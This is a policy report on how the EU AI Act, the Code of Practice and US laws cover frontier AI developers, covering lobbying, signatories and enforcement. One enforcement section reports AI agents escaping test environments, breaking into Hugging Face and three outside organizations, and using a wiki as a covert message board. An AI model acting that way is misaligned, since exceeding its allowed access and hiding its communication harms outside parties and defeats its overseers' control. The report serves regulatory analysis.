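Compute thresholds alone can exclude most of a company's competitors. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI was tracking three models trained with more than 10^26 operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. All of them would fall into the EU's top class, but only three would count as frontier models in the United States. Epoch's list is almost certainly incomplete, since it relies on estimates and many developers don't publish their training compute. Regulators have the same difficulty with foreign labs, because they have to establish how much compute a lab used before they can act against it, and the lab holds the records.

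A fixed threshold also becomes less effective as developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. The European Commission can respond by designating a model below 10^25 operations as a systemic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the official in charge could raise the thresholds but not lower them. A foreign lab that matched American models with a tenth of the computing power might therefore fall outside the Act until Congress changed it.

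State legislators have tried to cover such labs in other ways. According to CSIS, an early version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained on a larger one's outputs, if the computing cost at least $5 million. DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 probably prompted this clause, which the final law omits. A pending Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, covers developers that spent more than $5 million on computing for a model and more than $100 million on models over 12 months, regardless of the number of operations. By contrast, California's vetoed SB 1047 required both 10^26 operations and a computing cost of at least $100 million.

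The EU's open-source exemption matters most for models below the systemic-risk threshold. A foreign lab that publishes such a model under an open-source license doesn't have to name a representative in the EU, so the AI Office may have nobody there to contact about the lab's remaining duties. The FRONTIER Act has no exemption for open-weight models, and it lists the release of weights as an example of a change that could require a new risk assessment and transparency report.

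Fines are harder to collect from a company with no local assets. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that broke the reporting rules could owe up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. If the lab in the example ignored its transparency duty for 100 days, it could owe $100 million, a third of what it earned in three years. But foreign courts generally refuse to enforce another government's penalties, so the lab might never pay. The fine would deter the lab more if it had paying American customers or wanted to raise money in the United States.

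The EU has a similar problem even when a provider has a representative there. The EU AI Act's table of contents lists Commission powers to demand documents, evaluate models and request corrective measures. But under Article 54, a representative who has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act must end the arrangement and inform the AI Office immediately. The office therefore loses its local contact just as it learns of a possible violation.

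OpenAI's objection that Chinese companies probably wouldn't abide by state laws applies almost as much to the FRONTIER Act as to SB 53. The US attorney general's office has more resources than any state attorney general's, but the bill would give it no new way to collect from a lab in China.

There is another gap for copies of the weights that other people have downloaded. The EU Act places duties on importers and distributors, but the law firm Freshfields notes that these roles exist only for AI systems, not for general-purpose models. A website that only stores the lab's weights would therefore not be a distributor of the model. A company that modifies the model might become a provider, depending on the tests in the European Commission's guidelines.

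The FRONTIER Act likewise puts its duties on whoever trained the model. An American company that ran the lab's weights unchanged on its own servers would owe no reports, because it would have trained nothing. It could sell the model to American customers while the lab ignored the law from abroad. If the company fine-tuned the weights first, it might count as a frontier developer, because the bill adds the computing used for the original training to that used for later changes. But the wording doesn't settle who has "trained" such a model.

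The bill would have the most effect on copies of a model in an emergency. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and anyone who violated the order would face penalties of up to $10 million a day. An order would normally also cover modified versions and later models trained largely on the original's outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knew of the order and acted in concert with them. A cloud company that hosted the model under a contract with the developer would probably have to comply once it had notice of the order. A business that had downloaded the weights months earlier and never dealt with the developer might not have to, even though the order would formally cover the model it was running.

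Lawmakers could avoid some of these difficulties by regulating intermediaries with local assets. According to CSIS, SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to check who their customers were. That requirement could have helped with foreign labs that rented American computing power, but not with those that trained their models on their own chips at home. The later California, New York and Illinois laws do not require this of computing providers.

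## What did developers ask for while the EU rules were written and amended?

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, published in April 2021, applied to anyone who put an AI system on the EU market, wherever they were based. Under its terms, all of a developer's competitors in the EU would be covered too. Developers still spent much of the next five years asking for changes.

### Duties for developers or for their customers

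The draft reserved its heaviest duties for "high-risk" AI, meaning systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, education and credit scoring. It had no separate category for general-purpose models, and in 2022 lawmakers were considering whether to count these as high-risk too. Three OpenAI employees raised concerns about this possibility when they met Commission officials in Brussels that June. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) quotes the official record of the meeting, which TIME magazine obtained through a freedom of information request. TIME also published a seven-page white paper that OpenAI sent to EU officials in September 2022.

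OpenAI argued in the white paper that GPT-3, the precursor to ChatGPT, was not high-risk by itself, although customers could use it in high-risk ways. It wanted lawmakers to drop an amendment covering systems whose text or images people might mistake for human work, and to rely on labeling instead. It asked for permission to update its systems quickly for safety reasons without first going through a long official assessment. It also wanted exemptions for uses such as drafting job descriptions or writing exam questions that a person would then check.

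Google and Microsoft had similarly lobbied for the strictest duties to fall on companies that choose to apply AI to high-risk uses, rather than on the often larger companies that build general-purpose systems.

There is a decent case for moving duties from developers to their customers. A bank that scores loan applications with a model knows what the model is for and whom it affects, while the developer may know neither. But the bank can't retrain the model or inspect the data behind it, so only the developer can reduce some risks. This dispute is about how to divide duties along the supply chain, and moving them to customers would have relieved OpenAI, Google and all their direct competitors equally. As in the model by Laufer and colleagues, a developer can profit from such a shift even if safety declines.

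The European Parliament's version of June 2023 left out the amendment that OpenAI disliked, along with earlier wording that treated general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. It put "foundation models", roughly what the final Act calls general-purpose models, in a separate category with a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments and disclosure of copyrighted training material. OpenAI told TIME that it supported the separate category. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights. This doesn't prove that OpenAI caused the changes, since Google and Microsoft had also lobbied for much the same thing.

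A Commission source told Perrigo that OpenAI's staff did not explain in the June 2022 meeting what good regulation would look like. The white paper was more specific, but mainly about what to remove from the rules.

In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, questioned whether his company could comply with the EU rules at all. Eight days after asking the US Senate for a licensing agency, he told Reuters that the EU draft "would be overregulating". The Financial Times quoted him as saying that OpenAI would try to comply but would cease operations in Europe if it couldn't. Two days later he wrote that the company had no plans to leave, according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation*. TechPowerUp reported that he objected to the possible high-risk label for ChatGPT and GPT-4. Leaving would have given OpenAI's European customers to competitors that stayed,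 so the threat made sense only if OpenAI expected compliance to be impossible or extremely expensive.

### The late push for self-regulation

The supply-chain argument returned in the final negotiations. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper supporting "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, initially without penalties, Reuters reported. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, which was then only a few months old, similarly argued in public that the EU should regulate AI products rather than the underlying models.

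Some in the Parliament had suggested binding only the largest providers at first, most of them American. The three governments replied that customers might trust small European providers less if they were exempt. They wanted the code to bind every provider, though it would have very little force.

Fortune's *Sam Altman’s ouster brings EU regulatory debates into the limelight* (2023) carried a Reuters report that lawmakers and experts saw OpenAI's dismissal of Altman in November as a reason for strict rules rather than self-regulation. In December, negotiators agreed to keep binding duties for models and to allow codes of practice as a way to show compliance.

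### The Code and the calls for a pause

Independent experts began drafting the Code of Practice in late 2024. In an investigation published the following spring, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl accused large technology companies, particularly American ones, of lobbying the Commission to weaken the text. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* quotes their finding that these companies had "structural advantages from early on in the process". If that's right, it matters for the universality argument, because a company with better access to the drafters can shape a rule to suit its own business even when the rule binds everyone.

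The Code was due on May 2, 2025, but the Commission published it on July 10, about three weeks before the duties for general-purpose models took effect. By then two groups had asked for a delay.

On July 3, nearly 50 chief executives of large European companies asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on duties for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. The signatories included Mistral, the aircraft maker Airbus and ASML, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, so many of them were probably mainly customers of AI developers. They said the rules were unclear and overlapping and could threaten Europe's competitiveness in the "global AI race" (Agence Europe, *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door to generalised*). Separately, a group representing Apple, Google, Meta and several European companies asked for a delay of at least two years because companies were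 unsure how to comply. The EU refused, according to *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook* (Jackson, 2025).

A pause would have released all competitors from the rules for two years without bringing any more under them. That makes it an odd request from a developer whose objection is that the rules don't bind some rivals.

The complaint about coverage is stronger if it refers to the world market, as the phrase "global AI race" suggests. The Act treats Mistral and its American rivals identically in the EU, but Mistral can hardly skip its home market. An American developer can hold a product back from Europe and keep selling it elsewhere, and Jackson notes that Apple, Google and Meta had all recently delayed or canceled AI launches in the EU. The same rule could therefore place a heavier burden on a European company relative to its sales. Still, the executives mainly objected that the rules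 were unclear, and clarifying them would have resolved that objection without changing whom they covered.

Meta's main complaint was uncertainty. In 2024 it joined Spotify, SAP, Ericsson and Klarna in a letter saying that "inconsistent regulatory decision-making" made it unclear what data could be used to train models. When it declined to sign the Code in July 2025, it again cited legal uncertainty and said the text went beyond the Act. Google agreed to sign but worried about departures from EU copyright law and slower approvals, according to Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*.

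### One company's requests for the Omnibus

In October 2025, while the Commission was preparing the amendments that became the Digital Omnibus, a technology company sent it a detailed list of requests. The submission, *Call for evidence Digital Omnibus* (2025), is in the German parliament's lobby register. It has no company name at the top, so it shouldn't count for or against any particular developer, but it contains the clearest complaint about coverage from this period.

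The company criticized the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk, writing that it covered models no longer at the cutting edge while missing "highly capable models built more efficiently". The second objection concerns rivals that the rules don't cover, or that at least escape the heavier duties.

The company proposed raising the threshold to 10^26 operations and suggested a separate process for identifying models that perform as well with less computing power. Raising the threshold would by itself have freed models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations from the presumption of systemic risk. The separate process might have brought in some efficient rivals, though the Commission could already designate a model below the threshold. If the company's own models fell in that range, its proposal was certain to give it relief but might not have imposed duties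 on others.

Its request on copyright would have made coverage less equal. The company wanted EU copyright duties to apply only where EU copyright law governs the act in question, so that training in another country would fall outside them. It argued that applying the duties more widely would deter leading developers from releasing models in Europe. The change would have defeated the purpose of the Act's recital on models trained abroad, because a developer training in Paris would have faced stricter rules than one training in Texas and selling the same kind of model to the same customers.

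The company also opposed limiting simplification to small and medium-sized firms, arguing that this would create a "two-tiered system". Here it did want firms to be treated equally, but in relief from the rules rather than in the duties they impose.

### What the Omnibus changed

The Commission published its proposal on November 19, 2025. It justified delaying the rules for high-risk systems by citing slow implementation in member states and companies' need for time to adapt, according to Euronews (2025). Euronews also reported that the trade association CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, welcomed the package. The debate that followed was mostly about the rules for high-risk systems. *AI omnibus* (2026), a position paper from the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, describes the need to delay those rules as widely acknowledged. In April 2026, fifteen industry associations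 called for a rapid agreement and supported the new timetable, according to Agence Europe's *Europe’s digital industry still hopes to influence negotiations*.

They got the delay they had asked for. The main high-risk duties, which would have applied from August 2026, now start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

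Providers of general-purpose models got no such delay. The Omnibus left Articles 51 to 55 alone, which contain the thresholds and the duties on documentation, copyright and systemic risk. The law firm Steptoe confirms in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* that the new law doesn't suspend or defer these obligations. The changes that do affect model providers are narrower:

- The Commission can no longer formally approve a code of practice through an implementing act, a type of binding EU measure. It assesses whether the code is adequate and publishes the result, and providers can still use an adequate code to show compliance.
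- The AI Office now has sole authority over most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and over systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. It can inspect premises in the EU and impose fines.
- Model providers may process sensitive personal data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. Previously this permission covered only high-risk systems.
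- A company that supplies a model for use in someone else's high-risk system must agree in writing what information and technical access it will provide. The earlier text listed suppliers of systems, tools and components, but not models.

Providers of generative AI systems, including general-purpose ones, also got a short extension. For systems on the market before August 2, 2026, they had until December 2 to start marking the output as artificial.

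The second change itself creates a small inequality between providers. OpenAI answers to the AI Office for ChatGPT, while a company that builds a rival chatbot on another developer's model usually answers to a national authority. The last change moves some responsibility up the supply chain, the opposite of what OpenAI, Google and Microsoft wanted in 2022. The European Union made breaches of this last change punishable by a fine.

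*How Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back of digital rights* (2026), by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, matches the Commission's proposals to industry demands article by article. The October submission partly fits that account. The company got the wider permission to process data for bias correction and some extra time for marking content, but not the higher threshold or the limit on copyright duties.

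### How often coverage was the complaint

The table classifies each intervention by the reasons that the company or association gave. It leaves out the three governments, which weren't developers.

| Date | Who | Main reasons given | Complaint about unequal coverage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | OpenAI | Supply chain; cost and delay of official assessments | No |
| By mid-2023 | Google and Microsoft | Supply chain | No |
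| May 2023 | Sam Altman, for OpenAI | Difficulty of complying | No |
| November 2023 | Mistral | Supply chain | No |
| 2024 | Meta, SAP, Spotify and others | Legal uncertainty | No |
| July 2025 | Nearly 50 European chief executives | Legal uncertainty; timing | At most indirectly |
| July 2025 | Group representing Apple, Google, Meta and others | Legal uncertainty; timing | No |
| July 2025 | Meta, on the Code | Legal uncertainty; duties beyond the Act | No |
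| July 2025 | Google, on the Code | Copyright; slower approvals | No |
| October 2025 | Unnamed technology company | Outdated threshold; timing; copyright | In part |
| February 2026 | DIGITALEUROPE | Timing | No |
| April 2026 | Fifteen industry associations | Timing; simplification | No |

Unequal coverage was not the main complaint in any of the twelve, though it was clearly present in one, as part of the argument about thresholds. Most of these reasons come from press reports that quote a few sentences from longer documents, so the reports may have left out a minor complaint about rivals. The table has no row for Anthropic or the main Chinese developers, and their absence counts as neither support nor opposition.

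The low count is roughly what the universality argument predicts, since companies had little reason to complain about exempt rivals when the law formally exempted none of them. The argument's other prediction, that companies will support a rule once it binds everyone, fits the evidence less well. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Mistral all found other reasons to want the EU rules narrowed, delayed or applied to someone else. In the terms of the two-company model, they often behaved as though the burden of complying outweighed the benefit even when the rules covered every competitor.

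OpenAI has two reasonable defenses. It lobbied the EU in 2022, two years before it asked California to leave the matter to federal lawmakers, so it wasn't breaking a promise. Also, high-risk status for every use of GPT-3 would have been a much heavier burden than the published safety frameworks and incident reports that SB 53 later required, so a company could sincerely oppose that status and accept SB 53. This second defense is weaker for Meta, which was objecting to a voluntary code in July 2025, long after the high-risk label for general-purpose models had been dropped.

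## Who accepted the EU Code of Practice, and why did others refuse?

Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice in July 2025, but it is still bound by the underlying rules in the AI Act, which apply to companies whether or not they signed. A company's decision to sign or refuse is therefore rather weak evidence of whether it wanted those duties or meant to ignore them.

### What signatories promise

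Two of the Code's three chapters apply to all general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The transparency chapter includes a standard form for recording facts such as how the provider built the model, what kinds of data it used and how much energy training took. The provider gives the form to the AI Office on request and shares parts of it with companies that build products on the model.

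Under the copyright chapter, a provider promises to adopt a copyright policy, to copy only material it can lawfully access, and to obey the machine-readable signals that websites use to refuse AI training. It must also try to stop its models from reproducing protected works, and must accept complaints from copyright holders.

The safety and security chapter concerns only the few providers whose models fall into the systemic-risk class. It has ten commitments, which amount to roughly this procedure:

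1. The provider writes a framework explaining how it will assess and limit systemic risks, and gives the AI Office a full copy. The framework defines tiers of risk and the safeguards that each tier requires.
2. For each model, the provider identifies the risks. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
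3. It tests the model, works out how harm could come about, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. With some exceptions, independent outside evaluators must test the model too.
4. It decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a margin for error. If the risk is too high, the provider must hold the model back, restrict it or add safeguards, and then assess it again.
5. It puts safeguards on the model's behavior and protects the weights against theft.
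6. It sends the AI Office a report on the model, normally before release.
7. It reports serious incidents. The deadline is two days after it learns of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to people, property or the environment.

The provider must also assign responsibility for these tasks within the company and keep records. The European Commission notes that the risk assessment for models that power AI agents must consider how autonomously the model can act.

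The largest American developers already did much of this, including writing frameworks and testing their models for dangerous capabilities. The Code also lets each provider choose its own risk tiers. In November 2026, the signatories of an open letter to EU leaders complained that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They wanted the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

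Providers that sign the Code get simpler supervision. The European Commission says it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, and will treat those that need time to carry out every commitment as acting in good faith. Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission must also consider a provider's commitments under the Code when setting a fine. A provider can withdraw its signature at any time.

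A provider that doesn't sign the Code must comply by "other adequate means" and report them to the AI Office. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, in which the provider compares its own measures with the Code's. It also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

### The signatories

On September 9, 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies and organizations that had signed the whole Code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among them. The others were AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, IBM, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER.

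xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Meta was not on the list, and neither were Alibaba, Baidu or DeepSeek.

The list has changed since the first companies signed in the summer of 2025. As of April 17, 2026, the European Commission listed 28 full signatories. By September, eight small companies, including Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing, were no longer listed, and AI Studio Delta had joined. The eight may have withdrawn, or turned out not to be providers of general-purpose models. No frontier developer joined or left between April and September. The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*, which counted 29 signatories in April by including xAI, described Meta and the Chinese developers as notable gaps.

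### The reasons they gave

OpenAI announced on July 11, 2025, the day after the Code appeared, that it intended to sign. It presented the decision as part of its commitment to giving Europeans capable and secure models. But in the same statement it complained that Europe had too often focused on regulation, and said it was time to "flip the script" and help people who build things.

Anthropic was more enthusiastic, saying on July 21 that the Code "advances the principles of transparency, safety and accountability", which it had long supported, and that careful implementation would help Europe benefit from AI. The safety chapter requires the kind of framework that Anthropic had published since 2023, so signing probably committed Anthropic to less new work than it would have a developer starting from nothing.

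Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters in July that the company would probably sign once it had read the documents. He said Microsoft wanted to be supportive and welcomed the AI Office's direct contact with industry. Amazon and Mistral also signed, though we can't infer their reasons from their signatures.

Google signed the Code with reservations. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, wrote on July 30 that the company hoped the Code would give Europeans access to good AI tools. He warned that "departures from EU copyright law", steps that slow approvals, or requirements that expose trade secrets could discourage companies from developing and releasing models in Europe.

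xAI said the following day that it supported AI safety and would sign the chapter on it. It called other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and described the copyright provisions as overreach. Its objection was to the content of those provisions, and it would have applied just as well if every rival had signed.

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced the company's refusal on July 18. He wrote that the Code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained measures that went far beyond the Act. He also cited the large European companies that had asked for a pause, and predicted that overreach would hold back the release of frontier models in Europe and hurt European businesses that build on them.

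Kaplan did not say Meta refused because competitors such as OpenAI, Google or DeepSeek would escape the rules. The claim about European businesses comes closest to that argument, because a company in Paris with worse models might lose customers to one in Texas. But that complaint is about how strict rules affect Meta's customers, and binding more developers to the same rules would make that effect worse.

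The objection about legal uncertainty also doesn't depend on whether the rules bind every provider, but the charge of overreach might. Kaplan didn't name the measures he thought went beyond the Act. A possible example is the commitment to use outside evaluators, since Article 55 requires providers to evaluate models with systemic risk but doesn't say that outsiders must take part. If the Code does demand more than the law, its signatories carry a burden that refusers avoid, and a voluntary code can't remove that difference.

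Meta could have used this point to argue for universality, by saying that it would accept the additional measures if the law imposed them on everyone, but it didn't. The argument would have been awkward because Meta's main American competitors were signing. On Kaplan's own account of the Code, Meta would therefore be the rival not bound by the additional measures. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had better grounds to complain about unequal burdens, yet they signed after Meta had refused or without waiting for its decision. Presumably they expected the additional burden to be small, or thought that easier dealings with the AI Office would make up for it.

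Meta might have had another reason for refusing that Kaplan did not mention. It had released many of its models with open weights, so the safety chapter could have been a greater burden for Meta than for OpenAI, which can still change or withdraw a model after release. However, Mistral also publishes many of its weights, and it signed all three chapters.

Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek gave no comparable public explanation, so their positions on the Code are unknown. They may have objected to its terms, been unwilling to open their records to a foreign regulator, or decided that the European market wasn't worth the effort.

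### Support or the cheapest route?

In the two-company model, signing the Code can't distinguish the sincere company from the reluctant one, because the rule applies to both whether or not they sign. Suppose that complying through the Code costs a company 10, and that complying by its own method costs 12 because it must write a gap analysis and answer additional requests. Signing saves the company 2 whether it gains 12 from the rule or only 4. OpenAI hoped to save more, since it also asked California to accept its signature as compliance with state law.

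The same reasoning can explain a partial signature. Perhaps signing the copyright chapter saves a company 1 in its dealings with the AI Office but adds 3 to its expected legal costs, because copyright holders could quote its promises in court. The company would then sign the safety chapter but not the copyright one. xAI's decision fits this pattern, although xAI may also have meant what it said about safety. Google had similar worries about copyright but signed every chapter, so those worries alone don't explain xAI's choice.

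Mistral's conduct is the best evidence that signing the Code does not mean supporting the rules. It joined the call for a two-year pause in the Act's duties a week before the Code came out, then signed the Code, which explains how to meet those duties. A company can honestly think that a law arrives too early and still prefer the easiest way to obey it.

On the five-step scale of support, signing the Code ranks at about step three, endorsing a named text. It shows more support than a general call for rules, because outsiders wrote the Code and the AI Office can hold signatories to it. It falls short of step four, accepting a binding duty, because that duty comes from a law that Parliament and the member states had already passed, and a company can leave the Code at any time. Anthropic also praised the Code, which shows slightly more support than signing alone. Google's reservations suggest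 that it would have preferred a lighter text, but it still signed, while Meta did not.

Published safety frameworks don't distinguish the Code's supporters from its opponents very well either. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI have all published one, but so has Meta, which released its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, five months before it rejected the Code. The Code requires a provider to give its framework to the AI Office, but to publish a summary only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish their frameworks whether or not they signed the Code.

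### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year after the duties took effect, the AI Office could not fine anyone for breaking them, and compliance was uneven. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported in January 2026 that several major developers' training-data disclosures were still vague. Models on the market before August 2, 2025 generally have until August 2, 2027 to comply, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains.

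On August 2, 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules and, in the worst cases, to have a model withdrawn from the EU market. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. Providers can also be fined for giving false or incomplete answers to a request for information, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

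The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expected recipients to have signed the Code or to have complied with its three chapters in another way. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional safety questions. The Commission had told non-signatories much the same in advance. The Code remains voluntary, but the AI Office uses it as the standard for all providers.

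Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes two sets of questions from the EU. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent model theft, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said these companies had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. The Act requires that summary, so providers that sign the Code's copyright chapter must still publish it.

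Virkkunen also said that some providers received no safety request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. Cooperation seems to have spared some companies a formal request, at least at first. The Commission has not said how closely this group matched the list of signatories. *The EU AI Act Newsletter* said in June that the treatment of Code signatories would help determine how seriously companies took the new regime.

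OpenAI and Anthropic soon drew the most scrutiny, although both had signed. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that a Claude model had gained access to three outside organizations during testing. Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarized in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Uuk adds that the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

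OpenAI had meanwhile reported another incident, in which its agents used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Cornelißen notes that the Commission would not say when it received the report, although the Act requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order".

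By December 6, 2026, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings or a fine against any provider under the rules for general-purpose models. Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

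A case could fail because of the Act's research exemption. Both break-ins happened during testing, and lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers that stage. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment. The exemption is a gap in the Act's coverage, but it does not favor any nationality, since it would also protect a Chinese or French developer in the same position.

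Refusing the Code has not obviously hurt Meta so far. In *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, Borak (2026) mentions recent hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, but the proceedings that Bloomberg described concern only Anthropic and OpenAI, which signed the Code. That might reflect how serious the incidents were or how much each company disclosed. Meta did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted it, so it may have received a request too. xAI has faced a formal EU investigation related to its Grok chatbot, but according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), that case was opened against the social network X in January under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms.

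The AI Office is watching Chinese providers, though it is harder to tell how firmly it will act against them. Borak reports that the August requests went to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. MLex's *China’s DeepSeek faces EU AI Office regulatory scrutiny across range of risks* describes an internal document that lists government surveillance, military uses and misuse by criminals among the office's concerns about DeepSeek. None of these reports says whether DeepSeek received a formal request or answered one. If DeepSeek ignored the office while American signatories had to give it access to their files, those signatories would have a much stronger complaint about uncovered rivals than any they made when they signed.

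## Do the EU rules target American companies?

American officials have complained since early 2025 that the EU's digital rules single out American companies. This differs from the complaint that some rivals aren't covered, because a rule can bind every competitor and still do most of its harm to companies from one country. If that is true of the AI Act, a developer could oppose it and still sincerely want rules that bind everyone.

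Most of these officials were talking about other laws. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) restricts how a few very large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, treat competitors and business users. The Digital Services Act (DSA) deals with illegal content and transparency on online platforms. Neither was written to govern how companies train and release AI models.

### The complaints since 2025

In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws on U.S. tech companies", according to CBS News' *Vance warns EU against AI overregulation at summit in Paris*. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off, but the EU law he criticized for going too far was the DSA. The European Conservative's *JD Vance Chides von der Leyen for Censorship and Overregulation* reports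 that he also named the EU's data protection law, because of what it costs smaller companies. That objection is nearly the opposite of a claim that the EU targets large American companies.

Later that month, President Trump made the charge of unequal treatment directly. In the White House's *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion* (2025), a memorandum to his trade officials, he wrote that foreign rules on digital services were "more burdensome and restrictive on United States companies than their own domestic companies" and promised tariffs in response. The memorandum covers digital taxes, fines and limits on data flows, but does not mention the AI Act. Trump also told officials to consider any foreign regulation that "could inhibit the growth" of American companies, which might include rules that treat all companies equally.

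The administration turned to the AI Act in April 2025, when the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments opposing the draft Code of Practice. Bertuzzi and Whitford (2025) first reported the letter in *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models*. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Pressures Europe to Ditch AI Rulebook* (2025) reports that the Commission confirmed to the press that it had received the letter. The letter reportedly called the Code "excessively burdensome" (Agence Europe, *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice*), a complaint about burden that could apply to companies from any country. Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli, who covered the letter for Bloomberg, also mentioned the broader American charge that EU tech rules and fines unfairly target US companies.

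Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that when the Commission published the first list of signatories that August, the administration accused it of forcing American companies to sign. But signing offered French and Chinese developers the same advantages as American ones, and Meta had already refused to sign.

In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million under the DMA for giving users too little choice over how it used their data. Meta's Joel Kaplan replied that the Commission was trying to handicap successful American businesses while letting Chinese and European ones operate under different standards. He compared forcing Meta to change its business model to imposing a multibillion-dollar tariff. In August Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries with digital taxes or with laws on digital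 services and markets. He said such measures discriminated against American technology and gave China's largest tech companies a complete pass. His claim about Chinese companies was wrong for the DMA, because ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had been a gatekeeper since 2023.

On December 16, 2025, the US Trade Representative went further, accusing the EU of discriminatory lawsuits, taxes, fines and directives and threatening fees or restrictions on European companies. The companies named included Mistral, SAP, Siemens and Spotify, according to Fortune (2025). The administration was also preparing an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. That section lets the United States impose tariffs or other penalties on countries whose practices it finds unreasonable or discriminatory.

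The dispute in 2026 was mainly about the DMA and taxes. Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on imports from EU countries that planned new digital services taxes (Law360, *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*). In July, a group of US lawmakers asked for a Section 301 investigation of the DMA and the DSA (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). Two days later, the Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA. In USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026), Trade Representative Jamieson Greer called the fine part of an "increasingly aggressive approach targeting U.S. technology firms" and calculated that the EU's fines on Google totaled more than 2 percent of the EU budget.

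Trump announced a Section 301 investigation the next day, Superville and Binkley (2026) reported in *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*. An announcement alone doesn't open a case. The Trade Representative would generally still have to publish a notice and take comments, and there was no public sign of those steps by July 27, according to TrendForce (2026). In October the administration again warned that it would not lower tariffs on European steel unless the EU softened its enforcement of the DMA, according to a POLITICO report quoted by Penfrat (2026).

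| Date | Speaker | Rules at issue | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Vance | DSA, data protection, AI regulation in general | Excessive regulation; pressure on US companies |
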